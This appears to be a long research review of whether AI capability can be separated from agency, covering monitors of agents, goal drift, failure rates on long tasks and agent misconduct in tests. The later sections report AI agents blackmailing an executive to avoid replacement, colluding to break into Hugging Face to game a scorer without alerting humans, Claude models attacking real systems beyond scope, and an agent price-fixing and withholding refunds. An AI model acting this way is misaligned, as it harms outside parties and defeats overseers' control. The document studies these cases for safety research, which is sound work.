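The model may still have done long-horizon work, because a proof has many dependent steps. The model has to pick an approach, prove a smaller result, find that the next step fails and go back. METR measures a task's length by how long it would take a human, so an open problem that would occupy a mathematician for months is a very long task, even if a model finishes it in one session. In other respects the work is short, since the model runs only for that session and nothing it does has to depend on events after it answers. So a model can do long-horizon work with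 little autonomy and no distant goal.

But mathematics is an unusually forgiving test. The model made progress on about 9% of the problems, and people could easily discard its failures. A purchasing agent that failed on nine orders out of ten would bankrupt the company. An open problem also stays the same while the model works on it, whereas an airline may cancel the flight on Saturday night. Agents are hard to build partly because they have to deal with a world that changes and contains other people, and this may also be part of what makes them dangerous.

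The mathematical results strongly support the claim that a superhuman system need not act in the world, but they give much weaker support to the claim that it need not pursue goals. Within its session, the model kept working toward a proof through one obstacle after another, which is a kind of goal pursuit. Developers also commonly improve this kind of reasoning by rewarding correct answers. The design of Scientist AI would allow this only if the reward came from fixed data and never from the effects of an answer.

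### Why tools tend to become agents

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the independent writer Gwern Branwen argued that systems confined to giving advice will lose out to systems that act. His first reason is that a human who has to read and carry out each recommendation is slow and expensive, so a firm that lets its system act will beat one that doesn't. The growth of personal agents in 2026 supports this argument.

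His second reason would apply even if nobody were in a hurry. A system that chooses its own actions can learn more, because it can choose which data to collect, which experiment to run and which line of thought deserves more computing time. Suppose a machine with 1,024 settings works up to some setting and fails above it. An experimenter who picks the settings can find the limit in about ten tests by starting in the middle and halving the range each time. Someone who can only read records of randomly chosen settings needs about 1,500 records on average, because they must include both the last setting that works and the first that fails.

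This is a real advantage, but it comes from choosing questions well, and a system can do that without pursuing any outcome in the world. Bengio and colleagues propose using the Predictor's probabilities to identify the experiment that would reduce uncertainty the most. People or ordinary software could then run it. The 2026 paper allows searches and other tools on similar terms. A component that learns to pick them should count as successful only if it makes the predictions more accurate. Its findings may inform an answer but must not be used to train the Predictor to steer events.

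A competitor can let its model try things in the world, observe what works and train on the results, but the paper forbids this for the Predictor. If such practice turns out to be the best way to learn how to run a business or defend a network, Gwern will be right that the safer system is also the weaker one. His argument shows why people will be tempted to combine intelligence and agency, but not that the two can't be separated. A law that applied to every competitor could remove much of the temptation.

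### An answerer that guards an agent

Bengio accepts much of the economic argument. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, he said that people want agents and are building them. He said that in the short term, a non-agentic predictor could improve the monitors that companies place around agents they don't trust. For example, if an agent proposed a software patch, the predictor would estimate the chance of serious harm before anyone installed it.

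Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that such monitoring has limits. Under standard assumptions from cryptography, there are models for which no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell harmful requests from innocent ones. They prove a similar result for filters that check a model's answers, even when the filter has more computing power than the model.

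Ball and colleagues apply both results to Scientist AI. Bengio and colleagues had already said that a guard must be at least as capable as the system it guards. Ball and colleagues ask why anyone who had such a capable and trustworthy guard would still use the untrusted system. They also think carrying out an action is sometimes the only way to learn how harmful it is, in which case good judgement would require agency.

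The proofs show that some models can defeat every efficient filter of a given kind, but not that the models people use would. Ball and colleagues concede that the models in their main proof behave in a contrived way. A guard that catches most dangerous actions is worth having even without a guarantee. The point about learning through action is weaker, because people can run small trials themselves, as they do with new drugs, and give the predictor the results.

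Their question about the untrusted system is harder to answer. One reply is that the agent may have skills the guard lacks, such as years of practice at programming, while the guard only has to judge consequences. But if the guard is as capable as the agent, it would be simpler to build an agent from the predictor, with ordinary software that holds the goal and proposes actions. That system would have agency, but people could read its goal in the software and change it. Bengio agreed with Wiblin that the design is more compatible with agency than people have appreciated.

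### Does success at long tasks involve wanting?

Nate Soares would doubt that the goal stays in the software. In 2023, people commonly observed that AI models were bad at long tasks and that they didn't seem to want anything. In his essay on long-horizon tasks that year, Soares treated these observations as more or less the same fact, because by "wanting" he meant only steering reliably toward an outcome. He would expect a predictor good enough to plan a company's year to contain something that steers toward results, regardless of where its makers had written the goal.

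Paul Christiano replied in the discussion of the essay that this sense of "wanting" is too weak to support a conclusion about danger. If a system wants something only in that it plans well toward whatever goal a prompt specifies, people can change what it wants by changing the prompt. The usual arguments about AI risk depend on people being unable to do that.

Alexander Turner, known for his work on the power-seeking theorems, raises a related objection. He argues that a model's skill at pursuing a task when asked is poor evidence that it has inner goals that stay the same across situations. If he is right, developers should be able to build systems that do very long tasks on request and whose aims depend entirely on the request. The mathematics model seems to fit this. It looks for a proof when asked to prove a conjecture and for a counterexample when asked to refute it, with no sign that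 it prefers either outcome.

A defender of Soares can answer that some habits help with nearly every long task. A model trained on thousands of such tasks may have learned to gather more information than it needs, keep its options open and avoid interruption. Those habits would persist when the prompt changed, because they came from training. This is instrumental convergence again, except that the model picks up the habits by practising many tasks instead of reasoning deliberately about one goal. It is the most plausible way that making a model more capable could also give it lasting aims. The argument would be much weaker for a model trained only on proofs, since having more access or avoiding interruption doesn't help a system that answers once and stops.

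The connection Soares describes therefore seems real within a task. Between tasks, it probably depends on what the system practised, so it would result from how companies train agents rather than from intelligence itself.

### Whether ability is dangerous without agency

Even completely separating intelligence from agency would not make a highly capable system safe, because people could use it to pursue harmful goals of their own. In 2022, scientists at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American drug company, reported that they had changed a program that normally avoided toxic molecules so that it favoured them. In less than six hours it listed 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX. The program was narrow, far from superintelligent and had little or no agency. It made the hardest intellectual step easy, though producing the substances, which the scientists did not do, would still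 have taken skill and equipment.

An honest question-answering system with much wider knowledge would be useful to far more kinds of wrongdoer. Bengio and colleagues list weapons design and propaganda aimed at elections among the possible misuses of Scientist AI. They propose having the system check its own answers. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor internally estimates a 55% chance that they would and a 30% chance that giving that answer would lead to a harmful event, so the software around it withholds the answer.

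That works only while the software is in place. A user with full control of the Predictor could remove the check, or ask repeatedly what a skilled agent would do next and carry out each answer, which would turn the system into an agent with the user's goal. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge both dangers. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* concludes that the guarantee covers the Predictor without such additions, and that people must enforce the commitment to keep it that way because nothing in the Predictor does.

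Falling prices would make enforcement harder. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI job falls at least fourfold each year. If that continued, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost less than $1,000 in ten years. A government that can watch the handful of organisations able to spend $1 billion couldn't watch everyone able to spend $1,000.

A non-agentic AI system can still be dangerous, because people can misuse it to kill a great many others. Misuse differs from loss of control because a human supplies the motive and does the planning. The police can arrest that person, who usually also needs helpers, materials and somewhere to live afterwards. These limits are weaker for a government. A state or company that alone owned an obedient, superhuman question-answering system could gain enormous power over everyone else, even if the system had no goals of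 its own.

### Danger as a combination

Some writers attribute the danger to a combination of properties, so a weak agent could be unable to take over, and so could a highly intelligent system that only answers questions. Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) requires three properties. *Advanced capability* means outperforming the best humans at some tasks that bring real power today, such as science, hacking or political strategy. *Agentic planning* means making and carrying out plans toward objectives, using a model of the world. *Strategic awareness* means that this model represents fairly accurately what the system could gain from having power over people.

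In *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre (2025) defines full AGI as the combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, at or above the level of the most capable people. He would let companies build what he calls Tool AI, which can be very powerful as long as it doesn't combine all three.

The two lists overlap enough to look interchangeable, but they classify some systems differently.

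| System | What it lacks for Carlsmith | What it lacks for Aguirre |
|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | Power-granting skill, strategic awareness | Generality, autonomy |
| Mathematics model that answers one prompt | Plans that it carries out in the world | Autonomy |
| The Lisbon booking agent | Advanced capability | Top-level intelligence |
| Superhuman hacking agent that knows little else | Nothing, if it understands what control would bring | Generality |

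Carlsmith doesn't require generality, so a specialist such as the hacking agent can be dangerous if its speciality brings power and it understands its situation. Under Aguirre's test the same agent would count as a tool, although he wants developers to keep every tool as controllable as its abilities require. Carlsmith's list seems better for deciding which systems could seize power, because it covers what a system knows about power. Aguirre's test is easier for a regulator to use, because outsiders can see how long a system runs without approval, but nobody can readily inspect a model for strategic awareness.

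Aguirre proposes strict liability for developers who combine all three properties on his list, and protection from that liability for those who build more limited systems. This would work against the economic pressure Gwern describes, because the agent might still earn more but would cost more to insure. Carlsmith put the chance of powerful incentives to build the kind of system he describes at 80%, assuming it became feasible. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from such systems by 2070 at about 5%, and later raised it to more than 10%.

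### What would decide the question

One experiment would do more than further argument to show which side is right. It would train a large predictor under LawZero's rules and compare it with a model trained as an agent using the same amount of computing. The comparison should include tasks outside mathematics, such as planning a product launch while rivals respond. If the predictor kept up as the tasks got longer, intelligence would not need agency in the way Gwern and Soares expect. If it kept up in mathematics but fell further and further behind on the other tasks, separation would be possible only with a loss of capability that few companies would accept.

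The second experiment would test whether a model has aims that persist when its instructions change. Researchers could give one model hundreds of long jobs with unrelated or opposite goals, and record anything it did in all of them that its instructions didn't call for and the job didn't need. Keeping a password for the next step of a job wouldn't count as evidence, but keeping passwords after every job had ended would support Soares, especially if models with more practice at long tasks did it more often. If no such behaviour appeared as the tasks grew from hours to months, that would favour Turner, though less decisively, because a model with lasting aims might recognise the experiment and hide them.

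## Whether agents hold on to their goals over long tasks

A goal that a model acquires in training does little harm if the model stops pursuing it after an hour. People who worry about long-term planning expect capable agents to pursue a goal through every obstacle and fear that the goal will be wrong. People who study everyday harm don't need to assume this persistence, because an agent that loses track of its task can also hurt someone.

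Two faulty versions of the Lisbon agent could fail for different reasons. One has learned to minimise price alone, so it books a hostel 40 kilometres from the conference and would make similar choices on every other trip. The other has the right goal and does the job well for three days, then misreads its own notes and cancels the hotel. A check before each cancellation would stop the second agent's mistake, but the first agent needs a different goal.

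### A constant chance of failure

The simplest model of how agents fail at long tasks comes from the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*. He supposes that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, with the minutes measured in human working time. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last, calls this a constant hazard. The chance of completing a task of length t is then

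S(t) = 2^(−t/T)

where T is the agent's 50% time horizon. T works like the half-life of a radioactive atom, so doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. The model fits a task made of many small steps in which any failed step ruins the whole, which would mean that agents seldom recover from their mistakes.

The formula also predicts how long a task an agent can complete 80% of the time. Setting S(t) to 0.8 gives t = 0.32T, where T is the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, so its predicted 80% horizon is 19 minutes. METR estimated 15 minutes, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data.

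Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, fits much less well. METR put its 50% horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes, so its 80% horizon should be about 3 hours 52 minutes, but METR's figures imply about 70 minutes. The 12-hour estimate is very uncertain, and METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might move it to 8 or 20 hours. But even if the 50% horizon were only 5 hours, the bottom of METR's confidence interval, the 80% horizon should be 97 minutes.

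Part of the mismatch comes from failures on short tasks. Opus 4.6 occasionally fails at things a person does in a few minutes, and METR's curve is very sensitive to such failures. When METR changed the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, the 50% horizon fell to 9 hours and the 80% horizon rose to just over 2. A constant hazard would then predict an 80% horizon of 2.9 hours, which is less than one and a half times METR's figure, rather than three times.

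Other recent models also fall below the prediction. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, fitted curves to METR's data for ten leading models. The slopes of those curves imply that the 80% horizon is between 10% and 25% of the 50% horizon, compared with the predicted 32%. For GPT-5.3-Codex, which METR measured in the same month as Opus 4.6, the figure is about 14%.

OpenAI's own records allow a rough test of whether newer agents have a constant hazard, meaning the same chance of failing in each minute of a task. In October, its agents succeeded at 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks. A constant hazard would predict about 21% success on tasks twice as long (0.46 squared), but the agents achieved 35%. It would also predict that the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time is about a third of the length at which they succeed half the time, but Naam's estimate of 16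 minutes is far shorter than that. Agents inside OpenAI therefore fail more often at short tasks than a constant hazard predicts, and less often at long ones. However, staff may give agents only the long tasks that seem suitable, which would raise the success rate on those tasks.

### Whether the risk falls as a task goes on

Ord gave up the constant hazard in February 2026, shortly before METR published its result for Opus 4.6. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton that adds one number, k, to the formula:

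S(t) = 2^(−(t/T)^k)

If k is 1, the hazard is constant. If k is below 1, an agent that has survived the early part of a task becomes less likely to fail in the next hour, perhaps because it has understood the problem. Hamilton estimated k at around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. The table applies the formula to three workers, each with a 50% horizon of 12 hours.

| Shape of the hazard | 3-hour task | 12-hour task | 48-hour task |
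|---|---|---|---|
| Constant (k = 1) | 84% | 50% | 6% |
| Typical AI agent (k = 0.6) | 74% | 50% | 20% |
| Typical person (k = 0.37) | 66% | 50% | 31% |

The figures in the right-hand column are not very reassuring under either view of the danger. An agent that fails at four out of five long jobs will cause many accidents. But someone who can run 50 copies needs only one to succeed, and if the copies fail independently, a 20% chance per attempt makes at least one success almost certain. Repetition would help much less with a plan to escape human control, because the first failed attempt might alert people to the others.

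The hazard may only appear to fall, however. Suppose an agent has a constant hazard on each task, but 60% of tasks suit it and have a half-life of 45 hours, while the other 40% don't and have a half-life of 75 minutes. Over the whole set, it succeeds 80% of the time at 70 minutes and 50% of the time at 12 hours, which are the two horizons METR found for Opus 4.6. The hazard appears to fall because the longer tasks the agent completes are the ones that suited it from the start, not because it becomes steadier as it works. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025, and GPT-5's all-or-nothing results on most of METR's mid-length tasks make it plausible.

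Zhao proves that the usual success curve can't rule this out. Such a curve is even compatible with a hazard that rises during every task. Zhao learns more by comparing repeated runs. With a constant hazard, passing a one-hour task twice is as likely as passing a two-hour task of the same kind once. Passing twice is less likely if the hazard falls as the agent works, because the agent has to get through the risky early period twice, and more likely if the hazard rises.

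Using this comparison, Zhao found no clear sign of a falling hazard for any model in METR's data. He found signs of a rising hazard for all five leading models in the older of METR's two data releases. In the newer release, he found them for nine of ten models in the main analysis, but for none when he used only tasks that METR had timed people doing. A rising hazard would fit an agent whose early mistakes pile up, but it would also appear if long tasks are harder for an agent than their human times suggest.

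These curves show only whether an agent finished, so they don't distinguish an agent that kept its goal but couldn't write a piece of code from one that abandoned its goal. Telling these failures apart requires experiments in which each step is easy but keeping going is hard.

### Running a vending machine for a simulated year

In *Vending-Bench* (2025), by Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs, an agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine that costs $2 a day to operate. It finds suppliers, orders stock by email, sets prices and collects the cash. Each task is easy, but a full run takes more than 20 million tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The model's input includes only the most recent 30,000 tokens, so the agent relies on notes for anything earlier.

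Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, ending its five runs with an average of about $2,200, compared with $844 for a person who tried the task once. The model's worst run ended with $476 and no sales. In one failed run, it acted as if an order had arrived when it hadn't, couldn't stock the machine and then treated the business as closed. When the daily fee continued, it tried to report the charge to the FBI as a crime.

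Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between the breakdowns and when the model's memory filled up, which would have been the obvious explanation. In the FBI case, the agent stayed persistent. It formed a false belief, then worked steadily on a response that would have been reasonable if the belief were true. Long runs offer more chances for such a mistake, and an agent can't correct it if it never goes back to check the delivery date.

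Newer models have done much better. In Vending-Bench 2, which Andon Labs introduced in November 2025, an agent runs a simulated business for a year and has to deal with dishonest suppliers and late deliveries. Gemini 3 Pro led at first with an average final balance of about $5,500, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about $8,000 in February 2026. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could make about $63,000, so the agents' judgement could still improve a lot, but they kept ordering, pricing and selling for the whole year.

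Opus 4.6 also pursued profit unethically. Its instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise its balance. It promised refunds that it didn't pay, and in a version with several competing agents it fixed prices with its rivals. An agent like Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have been unlikely to sustain a year-long scheme of any kind, but Opus 4.6 kept to its assigned goal so firmly that the omissions in its instructions began to matter.

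### Pressure from a competing goal

An agent running a vending machine has little reason to pursue another goal. Rauno Arike and colleagues tested agents with competing goals in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025). The agents managed a simulated investment portfolio with instructions to pursue one goal, such as reducing emissions, while they received messages urging them to pursue another, such as profit. In some versions, the agent first had to work on a temporary goal for many steps and then return to the original. An agent could drift by buying shares that served the wrong goal, or by failing to sell shares that served only the temporary one.

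All the models drifted from their goals to some extent. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with additional prompting and support, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting. Drift was correlated with a growing tendency to continue patterns already in the record. A model that has just read 60 purchases made for profit is likely to make the next one for profit too, even though its instructions haven't changed.

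*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) repeated the trading experiment with newer models, which mostly kept to their goals under the same pressure. But when the record began with decisions by a weaker agent that had already drifted, many of the same models drifted too. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently. This matters for any job that outlasts one session or one model, because the next agent reads the last one's notes. If a cheap model had spent the first three days booking the Lisbon trip purely on price, a better model that took over on the fourth day might also book purely on price.

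Drift can also favor one direction. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) gave three programming agents instructions that conflicted with values such as security and privacy. The agents broke their instructions more often when obeying meant acting against those values than when it meant acting for them. The direction was fairly benign in this case, but the experiment is evidence that some drift is a return to preferences the model acquired in training rather than forgetfulness, which is closer to what the planning theorists fear.

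### Systematic and inconsistent errors

Alexander Hägele and colleagues measured the two kinds of failure directly in *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026). They ask a model the same thing many times and split its error in two:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how widely its answers scatter around that average. The paper defines "incoherence" as the share of total error that comes from variance. It compares failures caused by bias to misalignment, and failures caused by variance to industrial accidents.

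Suppose the traveller needs 60 minutes to change planes. One agent always allows 30. Its bias is 30 minutes, so its squared bias is 900, and its variance is zero, so its incoherence is 0%. Another agent allows 30 minutes half the time and 90 the other half. Its average is correct, so its squared error of 900 is all variance and its incoherence is 100%. Averaging ten answers would cut the second agent's expected squared error to 90, but the first agent's average would still be 30 minutes and the traveller would miss the flight.

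Hägele and colleagues tested models including Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about the models' own values. The longer a model reasoned or acted, the more of its error came from variance. This held even when they controlled for difficulty, so the effect wasn't only due to hard questions taking longer. Larger models were more coherent on easy tasks, but on hard ones they were often no more coherent than smaller models, and sometimes less.

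They also trained small networks to imitate a step-by-step procedure for minimising a known function. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, meaning that the larger networks learned the goal before they learned to reach it reliably. If advanced agents develop in the same way, they will probably cause more accidents and persistently pursue the wrong goal less often.

A drawback of the measure is that incoherence can rise even when both bias and variance fall, because it is variance's share of the total error. Suppose an agent allows either 20 or 60 minutes for the connection. Its squared bias and variance are both 400, so its incoherence is 50%. An improved version allows either 45 or 65 minutes, which lowers its squared bias to 25 and its variance to 100. Its total error is less than a sixth of what it was, but its incoherence has risen to 80%.

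A more serious problem is that the method compares separate runs, while the danger depends on what happens within a single run. Ten copies of an agent might settle on ten different wrong goals, and the experiment would record this as variance even if each copy pursued its own goal with complete consistency. The results are therefore good evidence that people can't easily predict which mistake a model will make, but much weaker evidence that the model will fail to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

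### Whether longer training removes the problem

Many people who expect dangerous agents think incoherence is a temporary weakness. They argue that training on longer tasks should reduce it, because an agent that drifts off task loses the reward for finishing. Results from Vending-Bench support this view. Within about twelve months, leading models went from occasionally collapsing to trading steadily for a full simulated year. The trading experiment also supports it, since newer models resisted pressure that had swayed older ones.

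Some of the weakness may come from the software around the model, called the scaffold, rather than from the model itself. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, surveyed 1,547 papers on long-horizon agents and found repeatedly that the scaffold limits how long a task a model can complete. The same model can complete measurably longer tasks in a better scaffold. Engineers can therefore fix part of the problem by improving how agents keep notes and recover from errors, without waiting for a new model.

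The same survey gives a reason to expect slower progress on very long tasks. Training usually rewards an agent for the final result, and a single pass or fail is less informative the longer the task. If an agent fails after 2,000 steps, the score doesn't show whether step 12 or step 1,900 was to blame. Developers respond by scoring individual steps, but then the agent learns to satisfy the person or system doing the scoring. Newsroom America likewise reports that reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, and is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Both problems arise when the task is to manage a real business for a year.

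Reliability has also improved less than the 50% horizons suggest. The 80% horizon, the length of task a model completes 80% of the time, was a quarter of the 50% horizon for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about a tenth for Opus 4.6, although the second ratio depends heavily on METR's choice of curve. Naam argues that the 80% horizon of OpenAI's agents on real work grew far more slowly between June and October than forecasts from METR's chart implied. It is still growing, however, and nobody has found a task length beyond which training stops helping.

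On the evidence so far, the reply is probably right about tasks of any fixed length, since agents no longer break down on the jobs where they did in early 2025. But people hand over longer jobs as soon as agents can manage the shorter ones, so agents tend to work near the limit of what they can sustain. Breakdowns could therefore remain common even as models become steadier.

Even if training makes an agent's behaviour consistent, the agent may consistently do something its principal did not want. For example, one agent always allowed 30 minutes for the connection.

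### One job at several lengths

A better experiment would vary a task's length while keeping everything else the same. Zhao proposes cutting one task off at several points and having agents attempt each opening portion many times. That would remove the main weakness of METR's data, which is that the long and short tasks are different tasks. He also suggests planting errors partway through to see whether agents recover.

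Researchers would have to score every step of a task to measure whether an agent keeps its goal as well as whether it succeeds. They could have an agent manage a simulated business for a day, a month and a year, with a hundred runs of each length, and record the first action in each run that served something other than the assigned goal. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses survival analysis in a similar way, estimating the chance at each of up to 20 steps that an agent makes the move that ends the episode. The same method, applied to the year-long runs, would estimate the chance at each step that the agent loses its goal, separately from the chance that it fails for lack of skill.

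The researchers would then let each run continue after the agent first departed from its goal. If the agent soon returned to its goal, or drifted from one irrelevant activity to another, longer tasks would mainly bring more accidents. An agent that kept working toward its new aim and got around obstacles to it would be the kind the planning theorists describe, even if every run had settled on a different aim. The most worrying result would be that most of the hundred runs ended up pursuing the same unassigned aim, such as holding more cash than the business could use, and that the share doing so grew as the task lengthened from a day to a month to a year.

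## What the misconduct of agents in tests shows about its cause

In the most serious incidents of 2026, agents broke into other people's computers while still pursuing the tasks that testers had given them. People who worry about long-term planning see this as an early form of what they predicted. People who regard agents as ordinary technology attribute the break-ins to badly run tests. A third possibility is that the models have become good enough at hacking to do what weaker ones could not.

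### What each explanation predicts

If the cause is *persistent pursuit of a goal*, the misconduct should serve the assigned task, become more likely when something blocks honest ways of completing it, and continue after warnings. If the cause is *rising capability*, stronger models should misbehave more than weaker ones on the same task. If the cause is *badly built tests or missing safeguards*, the misconduct should occur mostly where testers set impossible tasks, left networks open or switched off filters, and it should stop once they fix those faults.

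All three explanations can be true of one incident. An agent needs a reason to cross a boundary, the skill to do it and a boundary weak enough to cross, so removing any one of these conditions might have prevented the harm. A company can therefore be right that a properly sealed network would have stopped an incident, but this doesn't explain why its model was willing to attack. Researchers have to change one condition at a time to find that out.

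### Blackmail in a simulated company

*Agentic Misalignment* (2025), which Aengus Lynch and colleagues published with Anthropic, reports the best-known experiment of this kind. They put 16 models from several developers into simulated companies, where each could read and send email by itself. In the main scenario, the model's goal was to promote American industrial competitiveness. It learned from emails that the company was changing direction, that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon, and that the same executive was having an affair.

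Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used the affair to blackmail him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Llama 4 Maverick blackmailed him only after the researchers adapted the scenario, and then in 12% of runs.

Lynch and colleagues then removed the threat of replacement, the conflict over goals, or both. Either the threat or the conflict alone could lead models to do harm, but nearly all the models behaved properly when both were absent. Instructing models not to do such harm reduced the blackmail but didn't eliminate it.

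These results partly support the goal explanation, since a conflict over goals was enough to cause harm. But some models also resorted to blackmail when they faced replacement without such a conflict, so they were not simply protecting the assigned goal. They may have put some value on staying in operation, or they may have imitated the many stories in which a threatened character fights back. The experiment also shows that misconduct doesn't require a long task, since the model only had to read a few emails and write one.

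The main criticism is that the scenario was contrived. The emails contained everything needed for blackmail and little else, and the model had few other ways to protect its goal. A model trained on many thrillers might treat the affair as a cue for blackmail. Lynch and colleagues acknowledged this and said they knew of no such behavior in real use. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, criticizes research on AI scheming more broadly, comparing it to attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes, when researchers read too much into striking anecdotes.

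Contrived scenarios don't necessarily exaggerate the problem, however. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55% of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in 7% of those in which it said it was being tested. A more convincing scenario might have produced more blackmail.

To avoid hand-made plots, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Shadow Self*, had language models generate a large set of scenarios with no malicious request, and ran 21 agents through them. In one, an AI system summarises patient records for an overwhelmed hospital. Nobody asks it to break any rule, but it has a tool that uploads files to an outside service, which it might use to work faster. Misconduct of this sort occurred across the models tested. It was more common when a scenario included more realistic context, and the rate depended strongly on whether the scenario was presented as real. Safety instructions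 and filters had unstable or limited effects. Another AI model judged most of the results, and people checked some of its judgements.

Other tests have found less misconduct. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research and found no confirmed case. Agents therefore don't misbehave whenever they have the chance, which makes it more important to find out what triggers their misconduct.

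### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the model-hosting company Hugging Face. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which an agent has to use one specified flaw in a program to retrieve a secret. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they found a way to leave messages for one another.

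OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigate on its premises for six days. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

The test had serious faults. Its designers estimate that 30 to 40% of the programs can't be broken in the required way, and the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had usually been given one of these impossible tasks. OpenAI had also switched off the filters that normally stop its public model GPT-5.6 Sol from helping with cyberattacks. OpenAI also had warning. An outage on 4 July led to a security investigation, and OpenAI wiped an earlier message board on 6 July. It restarted the experiments the next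 day, and by 8 July the agents had built a new board.

Ross McKerchar of the security firm Sophos regards the break-in as mainly a failure of containment. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, he argues that security basics that have mattered for three decades still decide the outcome. A failure of containment explains how the agents reached Hugging Face, but not why they tried to.

The agents carried out the attack to pass the exercise. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the correct answers without solving the tasks. But they believed an automatic scorer would read their records and reject any answer obtained improperly, and they hoped data held at Hugging Face would show them how the scorer worked. Of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it. OpenAI was not running this check, so the agents could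 have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

This fits the goal explanation closely. The agents knew the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but such doubts rarely changed what they did. One reasoned that it should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were already taking part. In about 1,300 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did so. Of the 100 agents in the sample, 66 also wanted credentials or computing resources for general use, as the theory of instrumental goals predicts.

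The same theory predicts that agents will try to stay in operation, but some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to crash their own run and fail their own task, because the results would help the others. One coordinator asked a volunteer to accept "permadeath". An agent that cared only about its own score would have refused. OpenAI had apparently trained its agents to cooperate in some settings, and they may have treated messages from other agents as instructions. They may also have copied one another, as agents did in Vaid's experiments on the spread of cheating.

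About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI describes as highly persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. To judge whether persistence was the cause, we would need to know how many agents of each kind OpenAI started. Wijk and colleagues also had to rely on AI agents to read most of the transcripts, and the effect of training was outside the scope of their work.

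### Anthropic's four incidents

The news about Hugging Face led Anthropic to search its records of 141,006 test runs. On 30 July, it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had entered the systems of real organisations. It later found a fourth. In September, Anthropic examined the first three in depth in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*.

All four incidents happened in hacking exercises built by the same outside company. According to the instructions, Claude had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it access. The instructions didn't specify which systems were off limits, and Anthropic had turned off the safeguards that come with its released models. Each run involved a single agent and lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

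Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. It also searched briefly for money to pay for one step of its plan. When the test shut down an internal research model's practice target after 24 hours, the model went looking for the target and broke into an unrelated system. Claude Opus 4.7 spent about 1,800 actions attacking the right target without success, then found a real company with nearly the same name and attacked that. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally put its own target out of reach and tried to give up. The command for giving up didn't work, so the model carried on, got into someone else's machine, and tried to quit seven more times.

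In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept saying that they were in a simulation. It changed its view after testing whether they had good reason to believe this. Separate copies of Mythos 5 judged each piece of evidence from the incident in isolation and attributed 79% of it to real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly acknowledged such evidence in about 1% of its actions. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue.

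The company also replayed parts of the incidents, changing one detail at a time.

| Model | What Anthropic changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Added signs that the target was real | Went outside the exercise about as often as before (roughly 45%) |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Stated outright that the target was on the live internet | Always dropped its original route, though 22% of replays looked for a simulated one |
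| Claude Opus 4.7 | Added evidence that the company was real | Contact with the company's system hardly changed (69% to 67%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Added a notice denying permission | Contact fell to 23%, nearly all of it only reading |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Added an operator's message forbidding access | Contact stopped |
| Internal research model | Allowed it to give up without a penalty | Always gave up within four turns of losing its target |

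The replays are the best evidence for the faulty-test explanation. Two of the three models stopped when they had a clear rule or a chance to quit, which a competent tester would have provided from the start. An agent determined to finish by any means would have ignored the operator's rule and refused to quit.

But the effect of a rule could wear off quickly. Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next action, in 55% when one turn of its own work came in between, and in 40% when three turns did. Anthropic saw the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied closely. This is direct evidence for persistence, and it is a concern for long tasks, where an instruction from the first hour may be thousands of turns old by the second day.

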